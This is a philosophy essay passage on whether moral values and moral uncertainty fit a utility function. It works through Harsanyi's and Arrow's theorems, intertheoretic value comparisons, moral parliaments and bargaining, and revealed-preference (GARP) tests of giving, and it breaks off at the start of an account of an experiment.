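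Suppose Mara's friend asks what she thinks of his first novel, which is bad. She can tell him so bluntly, which is honest but unkind, or praise it, which is kind but dishonest. She can also try to be tactful, and if that works, her answer will be both honest and kind. If she loses her nerve, she will tell a clumsy lie that he sees through, which is neither. Suppose also that each answer scores 1 or 0 on honesty and on kindness, and that the tactful truth has an overall utility of 1 and the clumsy lie 0.

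Suppose Mara thinks the blunt truth is exactly as choiceworthy as a tactful attempt with a 60 per cent chance of success. The blunt truth then has an overall utility of 0.6, which is the weight of honesty. This also settles the weight of kindness. An even chance of the tactful truth or the clumsy lie has an expected score of 0.5 on each value, and so does an even chance of the blunt truth or praise. These lotteries must tie overall, so

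0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × U(praise)

and praise gets 0.4. If Mara instead judged praise to be as good as an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success, she would have to give up one of the three premises.

She can now rank answers she hasn't yet considered. Suppose that praising the dialogue and keeping quiet about the plot scores 0.7 for honesty and 0.8 for kindness. Its overall utility is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74, so it ranks above both bluntness and a tactful attempt with less than a 74 per cent chance of success.

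The three premises don't guarantee that the weights are positive unless we add the principle that an option better on one value, and at least as good on all the others, is better overall. The weights also aren't always unique. If Mara also valued generosity, and every answer was exactly as generous as it was kind, she could divide the 0.4 between kindness and generosity however she liked.

### What the weights mean

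The weight on each of Mara's values depends on the scale we use to score that value. If we score honesty from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, its weight falls from 0.6 to 0.006 and her ranking stays the same. So weights of 0.6 for honesty and 0.4 for kindness don't mean that honesty matters one and a half times as much to her as kindness.

Fixing the scale by its worst and best points doesn't measure the importance of honesty in general either. Suppose the honesty scale also includes perjury that sends an innocent man to prison. Perjury now scores 0, lying about a novel 0.9 and telling the truth 1. The step from lying about the novel to telling the truth has shrunk from 1 to 0.1, so the weight of honesty has to rise from 0.6 to 6 to keep Mara's verdicts the same. We can only say that, for her, the step from a lie to the truth about this novel matters one and a half times as much as the step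 from an unkind answer to a kind one.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem can't prove that a moral system must have a utility function, because its second premise assumes that it has one. Someone who doubts independence or completeness has no reason to accept that premise. For people who do accept the premise, the theorem determines what form the function must take.

The first premise is also demanding because it requires each value to supply a ranking of gambles on its own. It isn't obvious, for example, that honesty alone settles whether telling a white lie for sure is more dishonest than taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of committing perjury, though we can say which is more choiceworthy. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest that different parts of a good life may allow different kinds of measurement. Amounts of pleasure might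 have a true zero, as lengths do. Satisfied preferences might have a scale like temperature, with no natural zero, while the contemplation of beauty might allow only an order. If the contemplation of beauty does allow only an order, it doesn't have the kind of utility function that the first premise requires.

The third premise rules out placing any value on how honesty and kindness occur together. Mara might prefer an even chance of the blunt truth or praise to an even chance of the tactful truth or the clumsy lie, because the first guarantees that she is either honest or kind. These two lotteries tie on both values, so her preference would violate the third premise. A person who likes sandwiches and sunny days but is horrified by bread in the sun would also violate it. Hammond makes the corresponding assumption about people, that it doesn't matter how one person's risks are correlated with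 another's.

The usual reply is to add another value. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, discuss Ruth Chang's suggestion that more pleasure can make a life worse by making it unbalanced. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. The second seems at least as good in every respect. But if balance is itself a value, scored as minus twice the gap between the other two, the first life gets 0 for balance and the second gets −100. With equal weights, the totals are 100 and 50, so a weighted sum can rank the first life higher, as Chang's suggestion allows. Adding balance also works in Mara's case, because the blunt truth and praise are both unbalanced and the other two answers aren't.

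Hedden and Muñoz admit that one might object to this because, if balance is a value, we could make the second life better in one respect just by taking away half its pleasure. They also mention a view on which balance matters without being a separate value, because each further unit of pleasure or meaning adds less than the one before. If we add up the square roots of the scores, a life with (49, 49) gets 7 + 7 = 14 and a life with (100, 0) gets only 10, although its scores have the higher total. This fits Harsanyi's theorem only if the person also uses square roots to rank gambles on each value alone. If the person instead thinks that, for pleasure alone, a certain 50 units is exactly as good as an even chance of 100 or none, the two gambles tie on every value but not overall.

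If we can add values freely, we can write almost any utility function as a weighted sum, just as we can make almost any choices maximise utility if we can describe outcomes freely. Hedden and Muñoz limit which values can be added by defining a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value responds. For example, willingness to take risks makes a person better only up to a point, so the dimension is how close that willingness is to the right amount. This definition is sensible, but deciding what counts as a genuine respect takes moral judgment. Whether Mara's utility function is a weighted sum therefore depends partly on what we count as her values.

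### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Suppose a person can put options in order on each value but can't say how much more honest or kind one of them is. A teacher has three students who handed in a group project, and one of them did hardly any of the work. She can:

- A: give them separate marks and tell them all why.
- B: give them the same mark and speak to the idle student in private.
- C: pretend the project was lost and set each of them a test.

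| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A | B | C |
| Kindness | B | C | A |
| Fairness | C | A | B |

She might choose whichever of two options is better on more of the three values. Then A beats B on honesty and fairness, B beats C on honesty and kindness, and C beats A on kindness and fairness, so her ranking goes in a circle. This is Condorcet's paradox of voting, with values in place of voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May used the paradox in 1954 to explain experiments in which people's preferences between pairs of options often went in a circle. He thought we should expect this when a person's criteria conflict.

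Muñoz (2022) points out in *Sources of transitivity* that such a circle can arise even when no option's value depends on what we compare it to. Larry Temkin had traced failures of transitivity to values that do depend on the comparison. If Muñoz is right, someone who accepts Rachels's judgments about agony and mild pain could explain them as the result of combining several fixed values. But Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule for values. It takes no account of how much better an option is, so a huge difference in honesty could never outweigh two tiny differences in kindness and fairness.

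Majority rule isn't the only rule with problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's preferences satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2024), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate the theorem for words such as "athletic", whose application depends on several things at once. For one person's values, the conditions on a rule are:

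- Order only: the rule uses the order of the options on each value and no information about strength.
- Overall order: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of orders.
- Weak Pareto: an option that is better on every value is better overall.
- Irrelevant alternatives: how two options compare overall depends only on how those two compare on each value.
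- No dictator: there is no value such that the option better on that value is always better overall.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of values, no rule satisfies all six.

The teacher's three orders show the main step of a proof. Suppose honesty and kindness together always outweigh fairness. Then B is better than C overall. By completeness, either B is better than A or A is at least as good as B. If B is better than A, kindness has outweighed the other two values by itself. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity makes A better than C, so honesty has outweighed the other two by itself. Since other options are irrelevant, the value that won will win on that pair whenever the other two oppose it, and further steps of the same kind extend this to every pair. That value is therefore a dictator. (The argument needs some pair of values that together always outweigh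 the third. Weak Pareto says that all three together are decisive, and the same reasoning then shows that either one value or some pair is enough.)

### Giving up one of Arrow's conditions

A person can escape Arrow's theorem by giving up any one of its conditions. Majority rule violates transitivity. Ranking one option above another only when it is at least as good on every value violates completeness. Under this rule, the teacher could not rank any of her three options against another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that comparisons fail as often as the rule implies. Giving one value lexical priority makes that value a dictator, and the person then faces the same consequences as absolutists when there is any risk.

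Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, discusses engineers who choose between designs by several criteria. Criteria, unlike voters, are rarely equally important, and he suggests that one could count an important criterion more than once. This doesn't help the teacher. If she counts honesty twice, A beats B and B beats C by three votes to one, but A and C tie at two votes each, so her ranking still isn't transitive. If she counts it three times, it wins every vote, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense.

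She could instead give each option three points for coming first on a value, two for second and one for third. Each option then gets six points, which is at least consistent. But a system like this violates the condition on irrelevant alternatives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three orders each rank four options. Two put B first and A second, and the third puts A first and B second. With four points for first place, B gets 11 and A gets 10. If B drops from second to last in the third order, B gets 9 and A wins, even though A and B are still ranked the same way against each other in every order.

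Susan Hurley objected to the unrestricted domain. A voter could have had different preferences about the same candidates, but a moral value can rank a fixed set of options in only one way. Pretending that the project was lost couldn't have been the more honest option. This is a good reason to doubt that Arrow's theorem applies directly to one person's values. Some related theorems use only a single set of orders, but they require that any two pairs of options with the same pattern of rankings come out the same way overall. Someone who cares about how *much* more honest one option is will reject that requirement, because a small lie and a grave one can produce the same pattern.

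### Comparing the strengths of different values

Most people who weigh honesty against kindness think that it matters how dishonest or how unkind each option is. Muñoz gives scores to three philosophers for depth, elegance and funniness, whose rankings form the same circle as the teacher's. If we use his scores for her options, adding them up removes the circle:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
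| Honesty | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Kindness | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fairness | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 |

The scores must also be comparable across values. Suppose the honesty scores measure only relative differences in honesty, and nothing fixes how a unit of honesty compares with a unit of kindness. Then 1, 0.5 and 0 would represent honesty just as well as 10, 5 and 0. But the totals would be 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 3 for C, which reverses the ranking. Amartya Sen proved similarly that knowing how strong each person's preferences are doesn't help unless we can compare those strengths between people. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* extends this to people whose welfare has several dimensions, and finds that attractive ways of combining the dimensions depend on how far we can compare them.

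If we can compare units across values, a weighted sum satisfies the rest of Arrow's conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that this doesn't settle what the weights are, and they expect many sets of weights to be acceptable. If so, the comparison is vague, and the person has a set of utility functions, as Patricia did.

Hedden and Nebel doubt such comparisons because they find it nonsensical to compare how courageous a person is with how honest she is, or how much she knows with how much pleasure she experiences. I think they're right about amounts of courage and honesty, but Mara only needs to compare how strongly two considerations count for and against an answer. People do this whenever they decide that a lie would be too serious to tell just to avoid embarrassment. Mara fixed her weights by judging a choice between the blunt truth and a tactful attempt, which she could do without a common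 unit for honesty and kindness. But because the weights come from her overall judgments, they can't also explain those judgments.

Combining values is harder when they have different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel present a theorem of Anna Khmelnitskaya's about values that fall into groups, where values in different groups can't be compared. For example, one group might allow only an order, while another has a scale like temperature. Under conditions similar to Arrow's, together with a continuity condition, the overall ranking must depend on one group alone, and the others can't even break ties. Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the requirement that the overall ranking stay the same whenever we rescale the values in ways that preserve the information about each group. Mara's case supports them. When we multiplied her honesty scores by 100, her ranking stayed the same only because we also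 divided the weight by 100. A rule that kept the weight at 0.6 would have misrepresented her values, so we shouldn't object to a rule because its weights have to change with the units.

One can also compare levels instead of strengths. Suppose the teacher grades every option on every value from "terrible" to "excellent", and each grade means the same thing for every value and option. If A is excellent for honesty, poor for kindness and good for fairness, its middle grade is "good". If B is acceptable for honesty, good for kindness and poor for fairness, its middle grade is "acceptable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking options by their middle grade satisfies Arrow's other conditions, adapted to grades, when the number of graders is odd. Gaertner also mentions a grading method for combining criteria. But a grading rule ranks only outcomes. It doesn't determine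 how to rank an even chance of an excellent or a terrible result against a certain acceptable one, so a person can escape Arrow's theorem and still be far from having a utility function.

### Multiplying the scores

Multiplication avoids the need for a common unit. Suppose one answer scores 2 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and another scores 1 and 5. The products are 6 and 5. If we measure honesty in units a tenth of the size, they become 60 and 50, and the order is unchanged. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain that this works if every value has a true zero and no score is negative. Under a few further conditions it is the only method that works, apart from raising each score to some power first, and the powers then do the work of weights. (With negative scores, multiplication gives absurd results. A cruel lie that scored −1 on both values would get +1 overall.)

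Multiplying the scores also reflects the idea that some values are worthless without others, such as kindness without any honesty. The blunt truth (1, 0) and praise (0, 1) both get 0. But if Mara tosses a coin to decide between them, her expected score is 0.5 on each value, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the toss ranks above either answer. This violates independence, as Epstein and Segal's formula for Ann and Bob did.

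Mara could instead multiply the scores of each outcome and then take the average. The toss now gets 0, because both possible answers are worth 0. This version satisfies all four axioms, with honesty times kindness as its utility function, but it violates the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem. An even chance of the tactful truth or the clumsy lie is worth 0.5 and the coin toss is worth 0, although the two lotteries tie on both honesty and kindness.

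The second version seems much more reasonable. Bob may have a claim to a chance of the kidney, but honesty has no such claim, and Mara has nothing to gain from a toss that is sure to leave her either unkind or dishonest. D'Ambrosio and Hedden make a similar point when they reject the idea that every dimension must count equally. We treat voters equally out of fairness, which we don't owe to dimensions. So a person whose values depend on each other in this way has a good reason to reject the weighted sum, but not to give up a utility function.

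### Whether combining values creates conflict

Even a consistent combination might seem worse than the values that went into it. One model of inner conflict represents a value system as a network. Each value has a strength from 0 to 1. Each pair of values has a correlation, from −1 if they always recommend opposite actions to 1 if they always recommend the same ones. The system's internal conflict is

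−(sum, over all pairs, of strength × strength × correlation)

so it is high when a person holds two opposed values strongly.

Suppose two values, obeying orders to fight and loving one's enemies, have a correlation of −1. A soldier who holds only the first has strengths (1, 0), and a pacifist who holds only the second has (0, 1). Each has an internal conflict of 0. Someone who admires them both and averages their values gets (0.5, 0.5), with an internal conflict of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So averaging two systems that have no internal conflict can produce one that does. The averaged system may also be unstable, because the person could remove the conflict by giving up either value.

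In general, the average has the same conflict as we would expect from a system built by taking the strength of each value from one of the originals at random. Here there are four equally likely systems, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Only the last has any conflict, with a score of 1, so the expected conflict is again 0.25. If people's values have come to fit together better than a random mix would, averaging will increase conflict. But this depends on how the values are correlated. If the two values always recommended the same actions, the average would score −0.25, better than either original.

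The main problem with the model is that it treats every trade-off as a defect. Suppose a shopper prefers larger loaves of bread and also prefers cheaper ones. Larger loaves usually cost more, so by this measure her preferences conflict. It would be silly for her to fix this by starting to prefer smaller or more expensive loaves. If the bakery had a sale on large loaves, the conflict would disappear without any change in her values. And if the two preferences always conflicted, she could reach the lowest possible score by not caring about size or price.

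A defender can reply that the shopper's problem is easy because size and price vary by degrees, while moral values are often strict rules. A soldier ordered to shoot can't compromise between "always obey orders" and "never harm an enemy." The conflict is real, but a person facing it doesn't average the strengths of the two rules. They have to decide which rule has exceptions, or accept that some situations leave them no permissible option.

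Asking why a person holds values that seem to conflict can also help. If the shopper wants large loaves only so that she can shop less often, she can buy six of the cheapest loaves and freeze five. If she cares about size and price for their own sake, she can decide how much extra she would pay for a bigger loaf. Her preferences then have a utility function that includes both values.

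## Uncertainty between whole moral theories

Someone can know exactly what each moral theory recommends and still be unsure which theory is true. Suppose Nadia runs a school canteen and has to choose between a menu with meat and one without. She is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which only people matter, and 40 per cent confident in one on which animals matter too. The meat menu is slightly better on the first theory, because the children enjoy it more, but seriously wrong on the second, because of how the animals live and die.

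| | Theory 1 (60%) | Theory 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: menu with meat | 10 | −100 |
| B: menu without meat | 8 | 0 |

Catholic theologians argued about choices like this in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, which rules out the meat. Some Jesuits held that one may act on a principle that is at least as probable as the opposing principle, which allows the meat.

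The leading modern proposal treats doubt about moral theories like doubt about facts. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the sum of its scores on the different theories, each multiplied by the person's confidence in that theory:

- A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34
- B: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8

So Nadia ought to leave out the meat, although the theory she thinks more likely favours including it. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares this with wearing a seatbelt, which makes sense even if a crash is unlikely. With these scores, Nadia's choices fit a single utility function, provided that the description of each outcome includes which theory is true.

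### The missing exchange rate

Each theory's ranking leaves the unit of its own scores arbitrary, so we can divide all of theory 2's scores by 100 without changing its ranking. A then gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6, B still gets 4.8, and Nadia ought to serve meat. The verdict changes when a unit on theory 2 is worth 0.03 units on theory 1, and neither theory determines this exchange rate.

*Utility Quilting* (2013), a LessWrong post, shows the same gap with a lunch order. You prefer soup if your teeth are sore and a bagel if they aren't, but you won't know whether they're sore until the first bite. Even if you know the chance of soreness is 30 per cent, you can't choose until you know how much the bagel's better taste matters compared with the pain. If it matters a fifth as much, soup is the better choice, by 0.3 to 0.14. If it matters equally, the bagel is better, by 0.7 to 0.3. Similarly,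 a person unsure between several moral theories needs an exchange rate between the first theory and each of the others.

The post adds that if you are unsure of the rate, you can use its expected value. But the result can depend on which theory's scale you use to take the average. Suppose Nadia thinks a unit on theory 2 is equally likely to be worth one unit on theory 1 or a hundredth of one. The average is 0.505, so A gets 6 − 20.2 = −14.2 and B wins. If she instead asks what a unit on theory 1 is worth on theory 2's scale, the answer is 1 or 100, with an average of 50.5. A then gets 303 − 40 = 263, B gets 242.4, and A wins. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations, so she still needs a reason to take the average on one scale and not the other.

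### Where a common scale could come from

Some pairs of theories share a value that can set the exchange rate, as welfare did for the woman who was unsure about beauty. If both of Nadia's theories count the children's enjoyment, and she thinks this enjoyment matters equally whichever theory is true, she can measure everything else against it. But *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* points out that one theory might value only happiness and another only virtue, in which case neither theory has an exchange rate between happiness and virtue.

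William MacAskill has suggested that choiceworthiness is like electric charge. Some objects have more charge than others whatever units we use, and an act might likewise have more choiceworthiness on one theory than on another. This would let us compare stakes across theories if choiceworthiness were a real quantity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support that assumption, because its utilities only represent a ranking. If two theories ranked every option and lottery the same way, it is hard to see what evidence could show that one of them had higher stakes.

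A third approach weights each theory by its probability. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. In Nadia's case, A then scores 1 and B scores 0 on theory 1, and the scores are reversed on theory 2, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose she could also close the canteen for the day, which scores −10 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. The gap on theory 1 grows from 2 to 20, so B's score on that theory rises from 0 to 0.9. B's total is now 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, compared with 0.6 for A. Adding an option she won't take has changed which lunch she ought to serve. No single utility function can rank A above B for one set of options and B above A for the other.

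Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord avoid this by giving every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of spread, over all possible options. The rate then stays the same from one choice to the next. But there are infinitely many possible options, so someone first has to decide how much weight to give different sets of them, and according to the encyclopedia there is no obvious principled way to do that.

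### Riedener's axioms

Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, starts from the other end. He asks which options are better given a person's uncertainty about moral value, and proves that this ranking goes by expected value across theories if it meets two conditions:

- It obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- It satisfies a Pareto condition, which says roughly that it follows the theories where they agree.

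This resembles Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of values. The mathematics comes from a branch of decision theory in which the worth of a prize can depend on the state of the world. Here, the state is which moral theory is true.

The theorem assumes that theories are precisely comparable, so it doesn't by itself determine Nadia's exchange rate. But if she has a complete ranking, we can work out the rate from her judgments. For example, if she found the two menus exactly equally choiceworthy at 60 per cent confidence in theory 1, a unit on theory 2 would be worth 0.03 units on theory 1. Like the weights on Mara's honesty and kindness, this rate would describe Nadia's verdicts but couldn't justify them.

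Completeness is therefore the first axiom a critic should deny. If nothing settles how a slightly duller lunch compares with the suffering theory 2 describes, Nadia's ranking is incomplete. Riedener thinks that some plausible theories can't be compared precisely, and he extends the theorem to cover incomplete rankings. An absolutist would deny continuity, and a follower of Buchak could deny independence by being cautious about moral risks as well as ordinary ones. The Pareto condition is harder to reject, because it only requires Nadia to accept what all her theories accept.

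Riedener also proposes that a person's confidence in a theory is roughly the weight they give it in judgments of this kind. This makes confidence depend on the choice of scale. Suppose Nadia were 20 per cent confident in theory 1, its scores were three times as large, and theory 2's scores were half as large. The totals would again be −34 and 4.8. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she doubts a theory or thinks that little is at stake if it is true.

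### Theories that supply no numbers

Some theories don't have scores to compare. Makins notes that the Ten Commandments don't specify which violations are worse, let alone by how much. MacAskill and Ord, who defend expected choiceworthiness in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, accept that it is undefined unless the theories' judgments are quantitative and comparable.

Makins thinks that this limited scope, the missing exchange rate and a third problem, "swamping", all have the same source. Swamping is the familiar problem of tiny probabilities of vast stakes, applied to theories. Suppose Nadia were 99 per cent confident in theory 1, but theory 2 scored meat at −1,000. A would get 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 and B would get 7.92, so a theory she almost completely rejects would determine which menu scored higher.

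In each case, Makins argues, the trouble comes from taking the numbers from the theories. He proposes that Nadia ask how much she would want to serve meat if theory 1 were true, and how much if theory 2 were true. She then weights these desires by her confidence in the theories and adds them up. The desires are all hers, so they are on one scale. She can have them even when a theory supplies no numbers, and they needn't be as extreme as a theory's own scores. She could even suppose that an intransitive theory is true without having intransitive desires herself.

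Richard Bradley has argued that we can't compare a desire held on one supposition with a desire held on another. Makins replies that we make such comparisons with beliefs. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. Makins seems right that it also makes sense to ask how two such desires compare, even if the question is hard to answer.

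The bigger difficulty is that his formula ranks options by what Nadia wants, all things considered, which includes her self-interest. Makins intends this, because he is giving an account of how to pursue one's ends and doesn't think such an account can require any particular commitment to morality. But a moral ranking is about the strength of moral reasons. If Nadia wanted only to do what is right, her desires would have to match how much is at stake according to each theory, and the problems of the missing exchange rate and swamping would return. So Makins may show that an uncertain person can have a utility function, but it needn't be the utility function of her moral system.

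Jennifer Rose Carr's 2020 proposal still concerns morality but doesn't assign confidence to theories. Instead, Nadia divides her confidence among possible answers to how choiceworthy each option really is, whatever the true standard turns out to be. She might be 60 per cent confident that meat is better by 2 and 40 per cent confident that it is worse by 100. Its expected advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 100 = −38.8, the same gap as before. Yet she still needs some reason to think that the possible wrong is fifty times as large as the possible benefit. Ron Aboodi makes this objection in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* (2022). He argues that the problem of justifying value comparisons arises even without comparing theories, although he thinks people can still use Carr's method.

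One might also doubt that any credible theory provides *only* an order. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving it $4,999, and bombing a school. A purely ordinal theory can rank these options but can't represent the last as much worse than the other two, which is absurd. The paper suggests that such theories usually have some information about size, though not enough for exact numbers, and represents them with sets of functions, as one might represent Patricia's values. It acknowledges that if a theory really is purely ordinal, the resulting rules would forbid hardly anything except options that some alternative matches or beats on every function and beats on at least one.

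In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) argues more radically that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also argues that *every* theory of what to do under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If he is right, finding an exchange rate for Nadia's two theories wouldn't make the general method work. Its defenders would need to define moral theories more narrowly and justify excluding the other candidates.

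### Following the most probable theory

Nadia could avoid all comparisons by acting on the theory she finds most probable. She would then serve meat, however terrible that is under theory 2. Gustafsson, who devised many of the money pumps, defended this rule with Olle Torpman in 2014. They count two views as different theories if the views could ever require different actions. That makes the rule harder to believe, because someone who divides their confidence among hundreds of slightly different theories might have to act entirely on one that they think has less than a 1 per cent chance of being true.

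Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on *every* theory the person takes seriously, than another series they could have chosen. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose Nadia is 51 per cent confident in theory 1, and a book she will read next week is equally likely to raise this to 53 per cent or lower it to 49. She faces two choices:

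| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept today's offer | +1 | −10 |
| Accept next week's offer | −10 | +1 |
| Refuse either offer | 0 | 0 |

Today she follows theory 1 and accepts the first offer. There is an even chance that next week she will follow theory 2 and accept the second. Her expected value is therefore 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4 on theory 1 and −10 + 0.5 × 1 = −9.5 on theory 2. Refusing both offers would be better on both theories.

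Nadia follows whichever moral theory she is most confident in. As long as that theory stays the same, her choices fit its utility function, if it has one. But no single utility function can explain how her choices change with her confidence. When she is unsure between two theories, she switches at exactly 50 per cent confidence. An expected-utility maximiser would switch there only if one option was better on the first theory by as much as it was worse on the second, and that can't be true of every pair of options.

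Under a related rule, she chooses the option most likely to be right, taking all her theories into account. If three equally probable theories rank three options the same way honesty, kindness and fairness ranked the teacher's, the rule produces the same cycle of preferences, so no utility function fits it.

### Parliaments and bargains

Nick Bostrom has proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. If the delegates only voted, theory 1's delegates would win every time, because they hold 60 per cent of the seats. So the delegates first negotiate as though a random draw, weighted by votes, would settle each issue, and then the majority decides. This gives large delegations a reason to make deals with small ones.

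Suppose Nadia has a second decision to make, between C and D. Theory 1 scores C at 100 and D at 0, while theory 2 scores C at 0 and D at 1. If both decisions are open, theory 1's delegates will give up A, the meat, to be sure of C, and theory 2's delegates will give up D to avoid the meat. Nadia therefore chooses B and C. But if C is already settled, theory 1's delegates have nothing to gain from a deal, so they vote for the meat. Nadia then chooses A and C, although B and C was also available. A single utility function can't produce both choices, because it would have to rank each combination above the other.

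The parliament is appealing because it takes into account how much different issues matter according to each theory, without comparing the theories. It only requires knowing which issues matter most within each theory. Bargaining theory makes this idea more precise. One standard solution, due to John Nash, takes an option's gain over the outcome without an agreement, measured by each theory's standards, raises it to the power of that theory's probability, and multiplies the results. The best option has the highest product.

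Suppose the woman choosing between a hospital and a cathedral has £1,000 to give. She is 60 per cent confident that only welfare matters and 40 per cent confident that only beauty does. If each theory's gain is the amount its cause receives, the product is highest when the hospital gets £600 and the cathedral £400. Measuring beauty in different units multiplies every product by the same number, so the split doesn't change. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would give everything to one cause, and which one would depend on the exchange rate between welfare and beauty.

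Splitting the money seems a sensible response to her doubt, but the rule breaks independence. Giving everything to either the hospital or the cathedral scores 0. If a coin toss decides which cause gets everything, the expected amount for each is £500 and the score is 500. She would therefore rank the toss above both of its possible results, which no single utility function allows. Mara did the same when she multiplied her expected scores for honesty and kindness.

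Nadia can't divide her choice as she could divide money. If bargaining between the two theories doesn't settle the menu, a natural fallback is a draw with a 60 per cent chance of following theory 1. Any change to the draw that is better under one theory is worse under the other, so no bargain can improve on it. This leaves a 60 per cent chance that she serves meat, although the choice hardly matters under theory 1 and serving meat is an atrocity under theory 2. Expected choiceworthiness could avoid that result, but only by using the exchange rate between theories that bargaining was meant to make unnecessary. In a single choice like this one, that seems a good reason to attempt even a rough comparison.

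### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Some philosophers, called externalists, think Nadia is asking the wrong question. They hold that what she ought to do depends on the true moral theory and on her beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on her confidence in different moral theories. If they are right, whether morality has a utility function depends only on the true theory.

Brian Weatherson argues that someone who refuses a steak only because eating meat might be wrong cares about morality as such and not about animals, and that this is a kind of fetish. Riedener agrees that it may be better to act out of concern for animals. But if so, he says, refusing out of concern for animals and refusing out of concern for morality are two different options, and Nadia can include the difference when she compares them. He also grants that an ideal person might never think about what is *probably*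 right, but he is asking what people who aren't ideal should do. Telling them to follow whatever they care about doesn't help when they care about things that conflict.

Elizabeth Harman imagines a member of a Mafia family who is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. If what he ought to do depended on his moral beliefs, she argues, he would be blameless, and she thinks he clearly isn't. Riedener doubts that we know enough about the man to blame him, since people can come to hold false moral beliefs through no fault of their own. Even if Harman is right to blame him, it doesn't follow that Nadia should ignore her doubts, because unlike him she is unsure what is right and is trying to avoid doing something terrible by mistake.

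Another of Weatherson's arguments is that the uncertainty never ends. Nadia may also be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or follow her favourite theory, then unsure how to handle that second uncertainty, and so on. Andrew Sepielli replies that it can still be better to take more of one's doubts into account, even if one can't include them all. Philip Trammell shows that, under moderately strong assumptions, the different rules eventually agree about which option is best as one moves up the levels of uncertainty.

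Externalism also has trouble when a person's moral beliefs are connected with their beliefs about facts. Abelard Podgorski argues that it can then recommend an act that is certain to be worse than an alternative. Suppose the woman with £1,000 trusts a mentor who knows whether welfare or beauty is all that matters. The mentor has secretly picked the right cause, and she thinks it equally likely to be the hospital or the cathedral. She can send the whole £1,000 to whichever cause the mentor *didn't* pick, or send £100 to each. If only welfare matters, externalism favours the first option, because an even chance of £1,000 for the hospital is worth more than a certain £100. If only beauty matters, it favours the first option for the same reason, with the cathedral in place of the hospital. So under externalism she should send the money to the cause the mentor rejected, even though she knows that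 all of it will be wasted.

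## Tests of whether moral judgments fit a utility function

Economists and psychologists have no finished moral system to examine, but they have tested whether people's choices and judgments could come from a single ranking. They look for contradictions between a person's choices from different sets of options. The experimenter decides in advance what counts as an outcome, such as how much money each of two people gets, so nobody can remove a contradiction afterwards by redescribing the outcomes.

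### The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference

Suppose Leo has 60 tokens to divide between himself and a stranger. In the first round, each token is worth 2 points if he keeps it and 1 point if he gives it away. In the second round, the values are the other way round. He gives away 50 tokens in the first round and 10 in the second:

| Round | What Leo chose (his points, stranger's points) | What an even split of tokens would have given |
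|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 50) | (60, 30) |
| 2 | (50, 20) | (30, 60) |

In round 1, Leo chose (20, 50) over (60, 30). Since (60, 30) gives both people more points than (50, 20), he ranks (20, 50) above (50, 20) if more points for either person is better. In round 2, he chose (50, 20) over (30, 60). Since (30, 60) gives both people more points than (20, 50), the same assumption implies that he ranks (50, 20) above (20, 50). No utility function that increases with each person's points fits both choices.

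The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one. A person reveals that they consider A at least as good as B by choosing A when B was available, or through a chain of such choices leading from A to B. Under GARP, they must then never choose B when they could have had more than A offers.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's choices from budgets satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. Budgets here are sets of options that trade one good for another at a fixed rate, as Leo's tokens do. Hal Varian developed the theorem further in 1982. A single choice can't violate GARP, so a good test needs many budgets that overlap.

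### Giving money to a stranger

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave 176 students from economics courses choices like Leo's. Most made eight divisions, and 34 made eleven. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters carried out one of each student's decisions.

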